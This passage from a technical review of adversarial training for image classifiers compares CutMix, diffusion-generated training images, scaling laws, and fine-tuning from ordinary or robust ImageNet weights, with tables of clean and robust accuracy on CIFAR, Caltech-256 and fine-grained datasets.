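With $\tau=0.999$, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. Averaging helps most when the averaged networks are about equally good. Under robust overfitting, the later networks get steadily worse and make the average worse. CutMix prevents that decline, so the average keeps improving until the end of training. Without averaging, the best network trained with CutMix was no more robust than the best one trained with the standard shifts.

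The combination raised robust accuracy by about 3 points at each of four network sizes, and clean accuracy by 1 to 2 points. AutoAugment and RandAugment, two sets of alterations tuned for ordinary training, raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

CutMix helps less when real or generated images are plentiful. With the 500,000 pseudo-labelled photographs, it lowered the robust accuracy of a mid-sized network by one percentage point. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* found that, with a million generated images, neither CutMix nor four other augmentations improved on the standard shifts and mirror images. CutMix is therefore more interesting for a small dataset, since it adds almost no computation and needs no extra images.

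### Images from a generator trained on the same dataset

The most successful approach trains a second network to produce new pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used only generators trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier. The best was DDPM, an early *diffusion model*. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. *Better Diffusion Models* kept nearly the same procedure but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. The steps are:

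1. Train the generator on the target dataset's training images.
2. Sample new images. Gowal and colleagues drew 100,000 per class for most experiments, a million in all, and 100 million for their best networks. *Better Diffusion Models* drew up to 50 million.
3. Label them. Gowal and colleagues used an ordinary classifier with 95.68% accuracy. EDM can take a class as input, so each of its images comes with a label.
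4. Filter them. *Better Diffusion Models* drew 5 million images, scored each with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top 20% in each class. It skipped this step for larger sets.
5. Mix real and generated images in every batch and train adversarially with TRADES. The usual mix was 30% real to 70% generated for a million images, and 20% to 80% for more.

With $\alpha$ as the share of real images, the classifier minimises

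$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta),\tilde y\big)\Big]$$

The generated images don't make an epoch longer. On CIFAR-10 an epoch remains 50,000 images, for example 15,000 real and 35,000 generated.

A generator can help a classifier even when it is trained only on images the classifier already has. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the generated images filling in the space between the training images. They found each generated image's nearest neighbour using the features of a pre-trained network. For DDPM, the nearest neighbour was a training image 29% of the time, a test image 29% of the time, and otherwise another generated image. For MixUp, which blends two images, it was a training image 90% of the time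 and a test image only 4%. The DDPM images are therefore not just variations on the training set.

Even very poor generated images can help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixel values of each class and sampled from it, which gives coloured blurs. Replacing a fifth of each batch with these blurs raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

### Accuracy at each step

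WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 are wide residual networks with about 36 million and 267 million weights. Every row except the one for pseudo-labelled photographs includes weight averaging. Some of the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack combined with one further attack, which changes them by less than 0.1 points in the cases where RobustBench gives both. On CIFAR-10:

| Images added to training | WRN-28-10, clean | WRN-28-10, robust | WRN-70-16, clean | WRN-70-16, robust |
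|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.32% | 54.44% | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| None, with CutMix | 86.22% | 57.50% | 87.25% | 60.07% |
| 500,000 real, pseudo-labelled | 89.69% | 59.53% | – | – |
| 1 million from DDPM | 85.97% | 60.73% | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| 1 million from DDPM, with CutMix | 87.33% | 60.73% | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million from DDPM | 87.50% | 63.38% | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 1 million from EDM | 91.12% | 63.35% | 91.98% | 65.54% |
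| 50 million from EDM | 92.27% | 67.17% | 93.25% | 70.69% |

And on CIFAR-100:

| Images added to training | WRN-28-10, clean | WRN-28-10, robust | WRN-70-16, clean | WRN-70-16, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| 1 million from DDPM | 59.18% | 30.81% | 60.46% | 33.49% |
| 1 million from DDPM, with CutMix | 62.41% | 32.06% | 63.56% | 34.64% |
| 1 million from EDM | 68.06% | 35.65% | 70.21% | 38.69% |
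| 50 million from EDM | 72.58% | 38.83% | 75.22% | 42.67% |

DDPM images mainly improve robustness, and on CIFAR-100 they slightly lower the larger network's clean accuracy. EDM images improve both robustness and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a million EDM images improve the smaller network's robustness about as much as 100 million DDPM images.

Image quality seems to explain much of the difference. It is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. *Better Diffusion Models* varied FID by changing the number of denoising steps. With a million generated images at an FID of 35.5, a WRN-28-10 reached 88.92% clean and 57.78% robust accuracy. At an FID of 1.8, it reached 91.12% and 63.35%.

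The number of pictures matters up to a point. These figures are for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with EDM images and the same length of training in every row:

| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

Adding two generated images for every real one gives about half the benefit of adding a million generated images. The network has to train for longer to benefit from many more. With 20 million generated images, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, longer training made the network slightly less robust.

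An ordinary WRN-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowers this by about 10 points without generated images and by between 2 and 3 points with 50 million. Much of the loss therefore came from having too few images, as Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation predicts. The generated images also weaken the trade-off within TRADES. Lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 2 still raises clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1 point, but raising $\beta$ above 5 lowers clean accuracy without making the network more robust.

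Generated images also help small networks. Adding 100 million DDPM images raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 50.64% to 58.50%, which is higher than the much larger WRN-70-16 reached without them. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reports a similar result, in which a ResNet-18 beat a network with 16 times as many weights. It also reports that diffusion models were much more useful than generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator.

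Combining better objectives with generated images can help. HAT, using a million generated images and a variant of ResNet-18, reaches 86.86% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.53% and 56.66% for Rebuffi and colleagues' network of the same type. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 61.50% clean and 28.88% robust accuracy for HAT, and 56.87% and 28.50% for Rebuffi and colleagues' network.

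### Scaling, and images that people also misread

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the formula

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

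Here $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. $B$ and $E$ both depend on the FID of the generated images, so better images lower $E$ and make each image more useful.

Judging by the formula, earlier researchers had used too few images and networks that were too large. With the same compute as the previous record holder, a network with less than a third as many weights was about a percentage point more robust. The largest run used 300 million generated images and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. A network trained only on generated images still reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy, though the generator had learned from the real images.

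According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs.

To find out what the last 10% consists of, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. They judged 727 invalid, meaning the image no longer clearly showed its original class. In 39% of these, most of the human labellers made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

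The match is less exact than it looks, because the sample was only three researchers and they also misread some of the same 2,629 pictures before the attack. Those earlier errors account for roughly 3 or 4 of the missing 10 points. Even so, the study weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that a perfect robust classifier exists for CIFAR-10. If a change of 8/255 can turn a horse into something people take for another animal, the classes are closer together than the distances Yang and colleagues measured between existing images suggest. This may be less of a problem for large photographs, which contain much more detail than a 32 by 32 picture.

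### The records in 2026

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% was still the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench. A later method, MeanSparse, modifies their trained network and scores 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowers this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench record was the 42.67% that *Better Diffusion Models* reached in 2023.

*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that all the top adversarially robust models on the leaderboard use generated data. The best CIFAR-10 entry that used neither generated nor extra real images ranked 38th, with 86.10% clean and 58.09% robust accuracy.

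The leaderboard doesn't include the best published results. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), trained a large vision transformer with 50 million EDM images. The model reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Much of the lead on CIFAR-10 comes from training for 10,000 epochs. After 2,000 epochs, a smaller transformer had 71.31% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the WRN-70-16 in the table.

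Transformers also depend more on the generated images. The smaller transformer had only 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under PGD when trained on the real CIFAR-10 images alone, compared with 94.40% and 73.77% when 90% of the images in each batch were generated. It is therefore probably a poor choice for a small dataset without a good generator.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model to generate extra images and also trains the classifier to align its features with the diffusion model's internal activations, much as Renofeation matches a student to a teacher. This alignment consistently improved adversarial training across the datasets tested.

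### Datasets with tens of images per class

None of the networks in these tables trained with fewer than 500 real images per class, so the results don't show what would happen with 20 or 30. The nearest evidence comes from Tiny ImageNet, which has 500 training images per class, the same as CIFAR-100, but larger pictures and twice as many classes. *Better Diffusion Models* tried two generators there, each producing a million images for a WRN-28-10:

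| Generator | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| EDM trained only on Tiny ImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| EDM trained on all of ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The generator trained only on the target dataset added about 2 points to both clean and robust accuracy, while the one trained on ImageNet added almost 14 points of clean accuracy and 10 of robust accuracy. The two runs used different shares of generated images, but that is unlikely to explain such a gap. The ImageNet generator was trained on many more photographs of the same classes, so the comparison with a network trained purely from scratch is uneven, even though the classifier itself starts from random weights. Gowal and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet result, a gain of 5 points in robust accuracy, has the same advantage.

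A generator trained on 2,040 flower photographs would probably do worse than the Tiny ImageNet one. It could easily memorise the photographs and produce near copies, which would add little to the training set. FID wouldn't reveal this, because a generator that reproduced the training images exactly would get a perfect score. Gowal and colleagues saw a mild case of this on CIFAR-10, where the generator StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM, but its pictures were more often close to training images than to test images. Its pictures gave 58.17% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% for DDPM's. The coloured blurs wouldn't solve this either, because a Gaussian fitted to 20 photographs can vary in only 19 directions, so every sample would be a blend of the same 20 pictures.

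Poor labels are a smaller obstacle. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a labelling network that was only 74.47% accurate. A network trained from scratch comes close to that labelling accuracy on the bird photographs, at about 70%, but reaches only about 50% on the action photographs.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) addresses limited data by guiding the diffusion model towards images that should help robustness most. This guidance may make each image more useful, but it can't produce a feature, such as a bird's plumage pattern, that the generator never learned.

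A generator trained on other data could supply extra training images. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses models that generate images from written descriptions. A developer could use such a model to generate a thousand pictures of each sparrow species, or first adapt it to the 30 photographs at hand. The model would have learned what sparrows look like from a huge collection of captioned pictures, so any gain would be partly due to that collection. It might also generate inaccurate pictures of similar species, and the classifier would then learn the wrong distinctions. A developer willing to use outside data this way could also start from pre-trained weights, so the fair comparison is with adversarial fine-tuning.

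## Adversarial training that starts from ImageNet weights

Adversarial training can start from random weights, from ordinary ImageNet weights, or from the weights of a network adversarially trained on ImageNet, which is called *robust pre-training*. The robust accuracies below are for white-box attacks, except in the discussion of transferred attacks at the end.

### Robust pre-training on CIFAR

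Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a wide residual network on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They then continued adversarial training on CIFAR for just five epochs. The attack is PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
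|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Robust pre-training, then adversarial fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust pre-training added 11.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, and hardly changed clean accuracy. Most of the robustness seems to be in the pre-trained features, since freezing them and adversarially training only the last layer still gave robust accuracy of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100. Shared classes don't explain the gain, because removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered a smaller network's accuracy by only about one point.

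Hendrycks and colleagues report that ordinary pre-training gave no substantial robustness, but they include no figures. Five epochs may be too few for a network whose features an attacker can easily reverse.

The gain also depends on the baseline. Their from-scratch network classified all its attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 45.8% of the attacked test images, which shows robust overfitting. Robust pre-training adds less than a point on CIFAR-10 and about 5 points on CIFAR-100 over Rice and colleagues' from-scratch networks, stopped at their peak, although the attacks and training settings weren't identical. Training on generated images has since raised from-scratch networks well above all of these figures. CIFAR is therefore a poor test of pre-training, since it has enough images for a randomly initialized network to do well.

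### Larger photographs and fewer images

With larger photographs and fewer of them, the random start does far worse. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, adversarially trained a ResNet-50 from all three starts with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with PGD-10:

| Start | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust | Birds, clean | Birds, robust | Dogs, clean | Dogs, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
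| Random | 48.99% | 31.78% | 12.38% | 3.73% | 7.27% | 3.59% |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 64.66% | 39.86% | 53.30% | 19.68% | 41.99% | 13.32% |
| Robust ImageNet | 75.90% | 48.37% | 65.74% | 26.60% | 60.09% | 19.80% |

On the bird dataset, the randomly initialized network classifies one in eight unaltered photographs correctly. Starting from robust ImageNet weights gives five times that clean accuracy and seven times the robust accuracy. Starting from ordinary ImageNet weights gives accuracies in between on every dataset, so ordinary weights help here, although the CIFAR experiment suggests they don't.

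Longer training could probably improve the randomly initialised network's 12.38% result, perhaps considerably, though robust overfitting would limit the gain in robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained for 60 epochs, whereas Chin and colleagues trained their from-scratch bird network for about 960. The dog dataset's overlap with ImageNet also favours both pre-trained networks.

Robust ImageNet weights are the best of the three starting points, but classifiers trained from them still reach only 43.85% accuracy under AutoAttack on Caltech-256, 22.82% on the bird dataset and 12.30% on the dog dataset.

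### Why ordinary ImageNet weights can fail

In ordinary fine-tuning, the network starts learning the new task almost immediately because the pre-trained features already separate many of the new classes. In adversarial training, the new last layer has to learn from features that the attack has distorted. Training also changes the reused layers to make them harder to attack, which can destroy features needed for the new task.

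Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, measured the delay as the number of epochs until accuracy on unaltered validation images first passed 5%. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, this took about 10 of 50 epochs on Caltech-256, 25 on a dataset of cars and more than 30 on a dataset of aircraft. The networks that started learning latest also ended with the lowest accuracy.

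That correlation could arise just because harder tasks delay learning and lower the final accuracy. The training losses are more informative. On the cars, the loss on attacked images hardly fell during the first 20 epochs, and the loss on clean images stayed almost as high. The network was learning neither clean accuracy nor robustness at that point, rather than giving up one for the other.

Normally trained weights are not robust, but they seem to be a much better start for adversarial training when there is no new task to learn. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, starting either from random weights or from weights already trained normally on the same images. Starting from the normally trained weights raised the clean accuracy of a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from 64.0% to 69.4%,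 and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 37.1% to 41.6%. A small vision transformer gained 5.3 points in clean accuracy and 7.3 in robust accuracy.

### Raising the budget gradually

Ngnawé and colleagues therefore let the network learn the task before it has to resist attacks. Their method, *Epsilon-Scheduling*, multiplies the target budget by a factor that depends on the epoch $t$:

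$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

In a run of 50 epochs, the network trains on unaltered images until epoch $T_1=12$. The perturbation budget then rises steadily until epoch $T_2=37$ and stays at its full value for the remaining epochs.

They tested this on six pre-trained models, none of them adversarially trained, and five datasets: the birds, the dogs, Caltech-256, the cars and the aircraft. Four of the models had learned from ImageNet and two from captioned pictures. The attack is the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, with ten steps. Averaged over all 30 combinations, their results come to:

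| Budget | Fixed, clean | Fixed, robust | Scheduled, clean | Scheduled, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 20.6% | 76.2% | 36.0% |
| 8/255 | 19.4% | 8.2% | 69.3% | 21.7% |

At 8/255, the schedule raises average clean accuracy by 50 points. The gain varies widely because many of the fixed-budget runs failed completely. A Swin transformer, which processes an image in small windows, had 4.20% clean accuracy on the aircraft dataset with a fixed budget and 69.20% with the schedule. On Caltech-256, it had 68.87% with a fixed budget, and the schedule added 11 points.

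The schedule doesn't always raise robust accuracy. At 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 combinations, mostly on Caltech-256 and the dogs, where fixed-budget training hadn't failed. At 8/255, it did so in three. The schedule scores higher in every comparison on the paper's own measure, *expected robustness*, which is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. This measure heavily weights clean accuracy and resistance to tiny perturbations, so it suits a user who expects a mixture of clean and weakly attacked images better than one who faces an attacker using the whole budget.

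The ramp matters more than the attack-free phase. For the Swin transformer on the cars at 4/255:

| Schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full budget from the start | 60.20% | 31.90% |
| No attacks for 12 epochs, then the full budget | 1.90% | 1.40% |
| Steady rise over all 50 epochs | 82.30% | 40.30% |
| No attacks for 5 epochs, full budget from epoch 25 | 81.10% | 48.60% |
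| No attacks for 12 epochs, full budget from epoch 37 | 84.70% | 43.20% |

The network never recovers from a sudden switch from ordinary to adversarial training after 12 epochs. Singh and colleagues made the same kind of switch without a collapse, but they had over a million images, so each epoch gave their network far more steps in which to recover. The default schedule isn't the most robust one in the table. Reaching the full budget earlier raises robust accuracy by 5 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than 4.

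The failures at a fixed budget partly depend on the training recipe. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from ordinary ImageNet weights at a fixed 8/255, on three of the same datasets:

| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet start | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust | Birds, clean | Birds, robust | Dogs, clean | Dogs, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, Ngnawé and colleagues | 53.59% | 26.78% | 30.89% | 8.27% | 27.14% | 6.95% |
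| Scheduled, Ngnawé and colleagues | 67.56% | 23.01% | 59.49% | 8.68% | 50.89% | 6.92% |
| Fixed budget, Liu and colleagues | 64.66% | 39.86% | 53.30% | 19.68% | 41.99% | 13.32% |

Liu and colleagues' fixed-budget networks are much more robust than the scheduled ones and only 3 to 9 points less accurate on clean images. Liu and colleagues tested robustness with ordinary PGD, a somewhat weaker attack than the one used on the scheduled networks, but that difference is unlikely to explain an 11-point gap in robustness on the bird images. Ngnawé and colleagues chose their learning rate and weight decay by clean accuracy, in a search limited to half an hour, and then used the same settings with the schedule. The schedule clearly allows some training runs to succeed that would otherwise fail, but some of those runs might also have succeeded without it if the settings had been better.

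### Ordinary weights with a schedule, or robust weights

Ngnawé and colleagues also started from robust ImageNet weights. These are their results for ConvNeXt at 4/255:

| Start and budget | Aircraft, clean | Aircraft, robust | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, robust | Cars, clean | Cars, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 7.60% | 4.50% | 83.27% | 61.54% | 69.60% | 43.20% |
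| Ordinary, scheduled | 78.40% | 38.00% | 89.41% | 61.45% | 88.90% | 57.70% |
| Robust, fixed | 78.30% | 62.00% | 85.20% | 67.11% | 86.10% | 68.40% |
| Robust, scheduled | 80.20% | 49.70% | 87.92% | 66.89% | 88.40% | 63.90% |

With the schedule, ordinary weights match or slightly exceed robust ones on clean accuracy. They remain less robust, by 24 points on the aircraft dataset and about 6 on Caltech-256, even though they were pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet and the robust weights on the usual one. Robust pre-training therefore seems to provide a robustness benefit that ordinary pre-training on more data doesn't.

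The schedule is largely unnecessary when training starts from robust weights. On the aircraft dataset, the schedule raises clean accuracy by 2 points but lowers robust accuracy by 12, probably because the network loses some of its initial robustness during the attack-free epochs. On Caltech-256, it raises clean accuracy by almost 3 points with almost no loss of robust accuracy.

### Preparing the classifier layer first

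A network that starts from robust ImageNet weights still needs a new last layer, whose weights are random. Early in training, this layer's errors change all the reused layers, which can damage their robust features before the classifier has learned to use them. Hua, Gu and colleagues, in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, avoid this with Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI). They freeze the robust ImageNet features, train only the last layer on attacked images, and then adversarially train the whole network.

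The results below are for a Swin transformer with a budget of 8/255 and PGD-10:

| Dataset | Random last layer, clean | Random last layer, robust | RoLI, clean | RoLI, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02% | 59.12% | 94.18% | 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36% | 35.62% | 76.25% | 37.38% |
| Caltech-256 | 77.35% | 49.13% | 83.78% | 55.42% |
| Birds | 70.83% | 31.55% | 74.28% | 32.03% |
| Dogs | 65.85% | 24.79% | 91.55% | 45.57% |

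RoLI improves clean and robust accuracy on every dataset, but about two thirds of the average gain comes from the dog dataset, which is the least convincing case. Adversarially training only the last layer on frozen features already gave 91.55% clean and 45.45% robust accuracy there, so the second stage added almost nothing. RoLI mostly kept full fine-tuning from degrading a classifier whose ImageNet pretraining already covered these dogs. PGD also greatly overstates RoLI's robustness on this dataset, since robust accuracy falls from 45.57% under PGD to 30.90% under AutoAttack. The birds are a better test of a small dataset, and there RoLI adds 3.5 points of clean accuracy and half a point of robust accuracy.

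Preparing the last layer works only if the features are robust. With ImageNet weights trained without adversarial training, adversarially training only the last layer left robust accuracy below 5% on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256. No linear combination of features can be robust if an attacker controls all of them. Using a larger model trained on captioned images, also without adversarial training, didn't help.

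Developers can predict whether frozen robust features will suit a new dataset by first comparing a linear classifier with full fine-tuning in ordinary training, which is quicker than adversarial training. Hua and colleagues trained 51 models and found that the linear classifier's performance relative to full fine-tuning in ordinary training had a correlation of 0.90 with its relative performance in adversarial training. Initialising the last layer by ordinary training also gives much of RoLI's benefit, without the computation needed to attack images in the first stage. On Caltech-256, it led to 83.23% clean and 52.85% robust accuracy.

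TWINS, Liu and colleagues' method, preserves a different part of the robustly pre-trained network, its normalisation statistics. It trains two copies of the network that share weights but have separate normalisation layers. The first copy normalises with the average and spread of activations on the current target images, and the second keeps the values from robust pre-training. Each copy processes half of every batch of attacked images, and the developer discards the second copy after training. TWINS added an average of 2.18 points of clean accuracy and 1.21 points of accuracy under AutoAttack across the same five datasets.

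Some of that gain comes from reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping would also do. On CIFAR-100, TWINS led plain adversarial fine-tuning by 2.6 points under PGD-10 at the end of training, but the two methods differed by only 0.2 points at their best epochs. At the best epochs, plain fine-tuning was slightly better on the dog dataset, but TWINS still led by 2 points on the bird dataset.

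Liu and colleagues also tried two more direct ways to preserve robustness. One penalised changes in the features, much as DELTA does, and the other kept training on ImageNet images alongside the new ones. Neither helped on CIFAR-10, and on Caltech-256 both lowered robust accuracy. Holding the network too close to its starting point seems to prevent it from learning the new task.

### Robust pre-training followed by ordinary fine-tuning

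If the starting features are robust, a developer might hope to skip adversarial training on the small dataset altogether. Zhang and colleagues compared this option with others, using a ResNet-18 and PGD-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in percent:

| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Pets | Flowers | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, then ordinary | 89.78 / 15.70 | 91.98 / 27.86 | 81.25 / 18.57 | 78.93 / 22.30 | 95.54 / 1.34 |
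| Ordinary, then adversarial | 40.28 / 31.56 | 90.55 / 71.93 | 70.38 / 44.04 | 70.35 / 52.77 | 80.68 / 74.53 |
| Robust, then ordinary | 86.02 / 75.44 | 86.23 / 77.98 | 61.87 / 45.49 | 70.48 / 44.50 | 95.78 / 66.10 |
| Robust, then adversarial | 71.52 / 64.49 | 81.31 / 77.28 | 65.39 / 59.02 | 67.54 / 58.48 | 90.88 / 86.93 |
| Robust, then smoothed | 86.48 / 77.73 | 87.17 / 81.41 | 64.83 / 53.46 | 70.04 / 47.93 | 95.62 / 88.63 |

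On the pet dataset, ordinary pre-training followed by adversarial fine-tuning gives 40.28% clean accuracy and 31.56% robust accuracy, while robust pre-training followed by ordinary fine-tuning gives 86.02% and 75.44%. The pet dataset is an outlier, since adversarial fine-tuning from ordinary weights has higher clean accuracy on the flower and car datasets, and the two methods are level on the food dataset. The 40.28% seems to come from the kind of failed run that Epsilon-Scheduling prevents.

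Zhang and colleagues measured these robust accuracies at a small perturbation budget of 0.5, which probably means 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual 8/255. Ordinary fine-tuning can preserve enough robustness to withstand perturbations this small but not those of the usual size. Hua and colleagues tested this at 8/255 with a Swin transformer on Caltech-256. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network from robust weights gave only about 1% of the robust accuracy of adversarial fine-tuning. An ordinary linear classifier on frozen robust features reached 87% of the robust accuracy of its adversarially trained counterpart. A developer who wants to skip adversarial fine-tuning should therefore keep the robust features frozen, provided that they suit the task.

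The last row of the table adds a penalty on how steeply the features change under attack. For each training image $x_i$, the attacker looks for the nearby image $x_i'$ that maximises

$$\frac{\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_i')\rVert_1}{\lVert x_i-x_i'\rVert_\infty}$$

where $f$ gives the features, and training keeps the average of this ratio low. ImageNet features were about 11 times as steep as purpose-trained ones on pictures of letters, which is one reason to expect trouble when the new images look unlike ImageNet. The penalty gave the highest robust accuracy on five of the seven datasets in the study, with almost the same clean accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning from robust weights. The comparison used only PGD-10, though, and a method that flattens features may also deprive PGD of a useful gradient.

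Zhang and colleagues' car figures, 61.87% against 81.25%, suggest that a robust start greatly reduces clean accuracy when the developer then fine-tunes normally. But Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found almost no loss on 12 datasets, and often a gain. With full fine-tuning, robust and ordinary starts both reached 91.37% on the cars. The robust start was ahead on Caltech-256 (87.92% against 86.54%) and level on the flowers within the margin of error (96.94% against 97.13%). With frozen features, it was at least as accurate on every dataset.

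The difference probably comes from choosing the pre-training budget to suit the dataset. Salman and colleagues searched over architectures and budgets, and the best budget for most of the datasets was about a tenth of the best one for CIFAR. A network trained to ignore changes below some size will also miss any difference between classes below that size. Two models of car may differ only in such details, unlike the classes in CIFAR-10. A developer who wants a robust model for its clean accuracy should therefore pick a mildly robust one, but that model will also pass on less robustness. Salman and colleagues measured only clean accuracy after fine-tuning, so their results don't show the best compromise between accuracy and robustness.

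### A broader comparison of pre-trained models

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) gives reason to doubt that robust pre-training is necessary, as Liu and colleagues and Hua and colleagues claim. It covers 40 pre-trained models, two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES) and six small datasets, including flowers, pets, cars and satellite images. All training uses a perturbation limit of 4/255. Each network's score combines its accuracy on clean images, on images attacked by AutoAttack under three measures of perturbation size, and on images with common damage such as blur.

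After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt with ordinary pre-training on the larger version of ImageNet, fine-tuned with TRADES, ranked first. It averaged about 66% accuracy over all datasets and tests. The best network with robust pre-training came ninth. When training was limited to 5 epochs or to the last layer, networks with robust pre-training took the top three places, but the best average accuracy was only about 41% and 43%, respectively.

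This fits the delay that Ngnawé and colleagues measured, because a network that starts without robustness needs time to acquire it. It also makes Hendrycks and colleagues' result less surprising, since they fine-tuned for 5 epochs. A related cause may explain the good results with TRADES, whose loss on unaltered images lets the network learn the new task while attacks still defeat it.

The ranking doesn't show which initialization gives more robustness at a given budget. Only five of the 40 models had robust pre-training, and all five used the standard ImageNet rather than the larger version used for the top-ranked model. The score also includes clean accuracy and robustness to blur. In Ngnawé and colleagues' comparison, which measured robustness to attacks separately, the robustly pre-trained initialization still did better under attack. The guide didn't test random initialization, so it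 can't show how far behind it would be.

A developer who needs a compact network may have a limited choice of starting weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports that no robustly pre-trained models with 5 to 10 million parameters were available.

### One-step training and the cost of each start

Replacing PGD with one-step FGSM would save most of the computation in adversarial fine-tuning. This is risky when training starts from random weights because of *catastrophic overfitting*, in which the network learns to resist FGSM but suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, observed this in a ResNet-50 trained from scratch at 8/255.

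Two vision transformers fine-tuned from robust ImageNet weights did not overfit catastrophically at perturbation sizes of 4/255 or 8/255. For the Swin transformer, one-step training lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, and slightly raised clean accuracy. Full fine-tuning led to catastrophic overfitting at 16/255, but training only the last layer stayed stable up to 32/255, perhaps because the network cannot reach the overfitted solution when its features are frozen.

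The saving is large. These are hours on one A100 GPU for 40 epochs on Caltech-256:

| Weights that train | Ordinary training | PGD with 7 steps | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3 | 13.5 | 3.8 |
| Last layer only | 0.7 | 12.0 | 2.3 |

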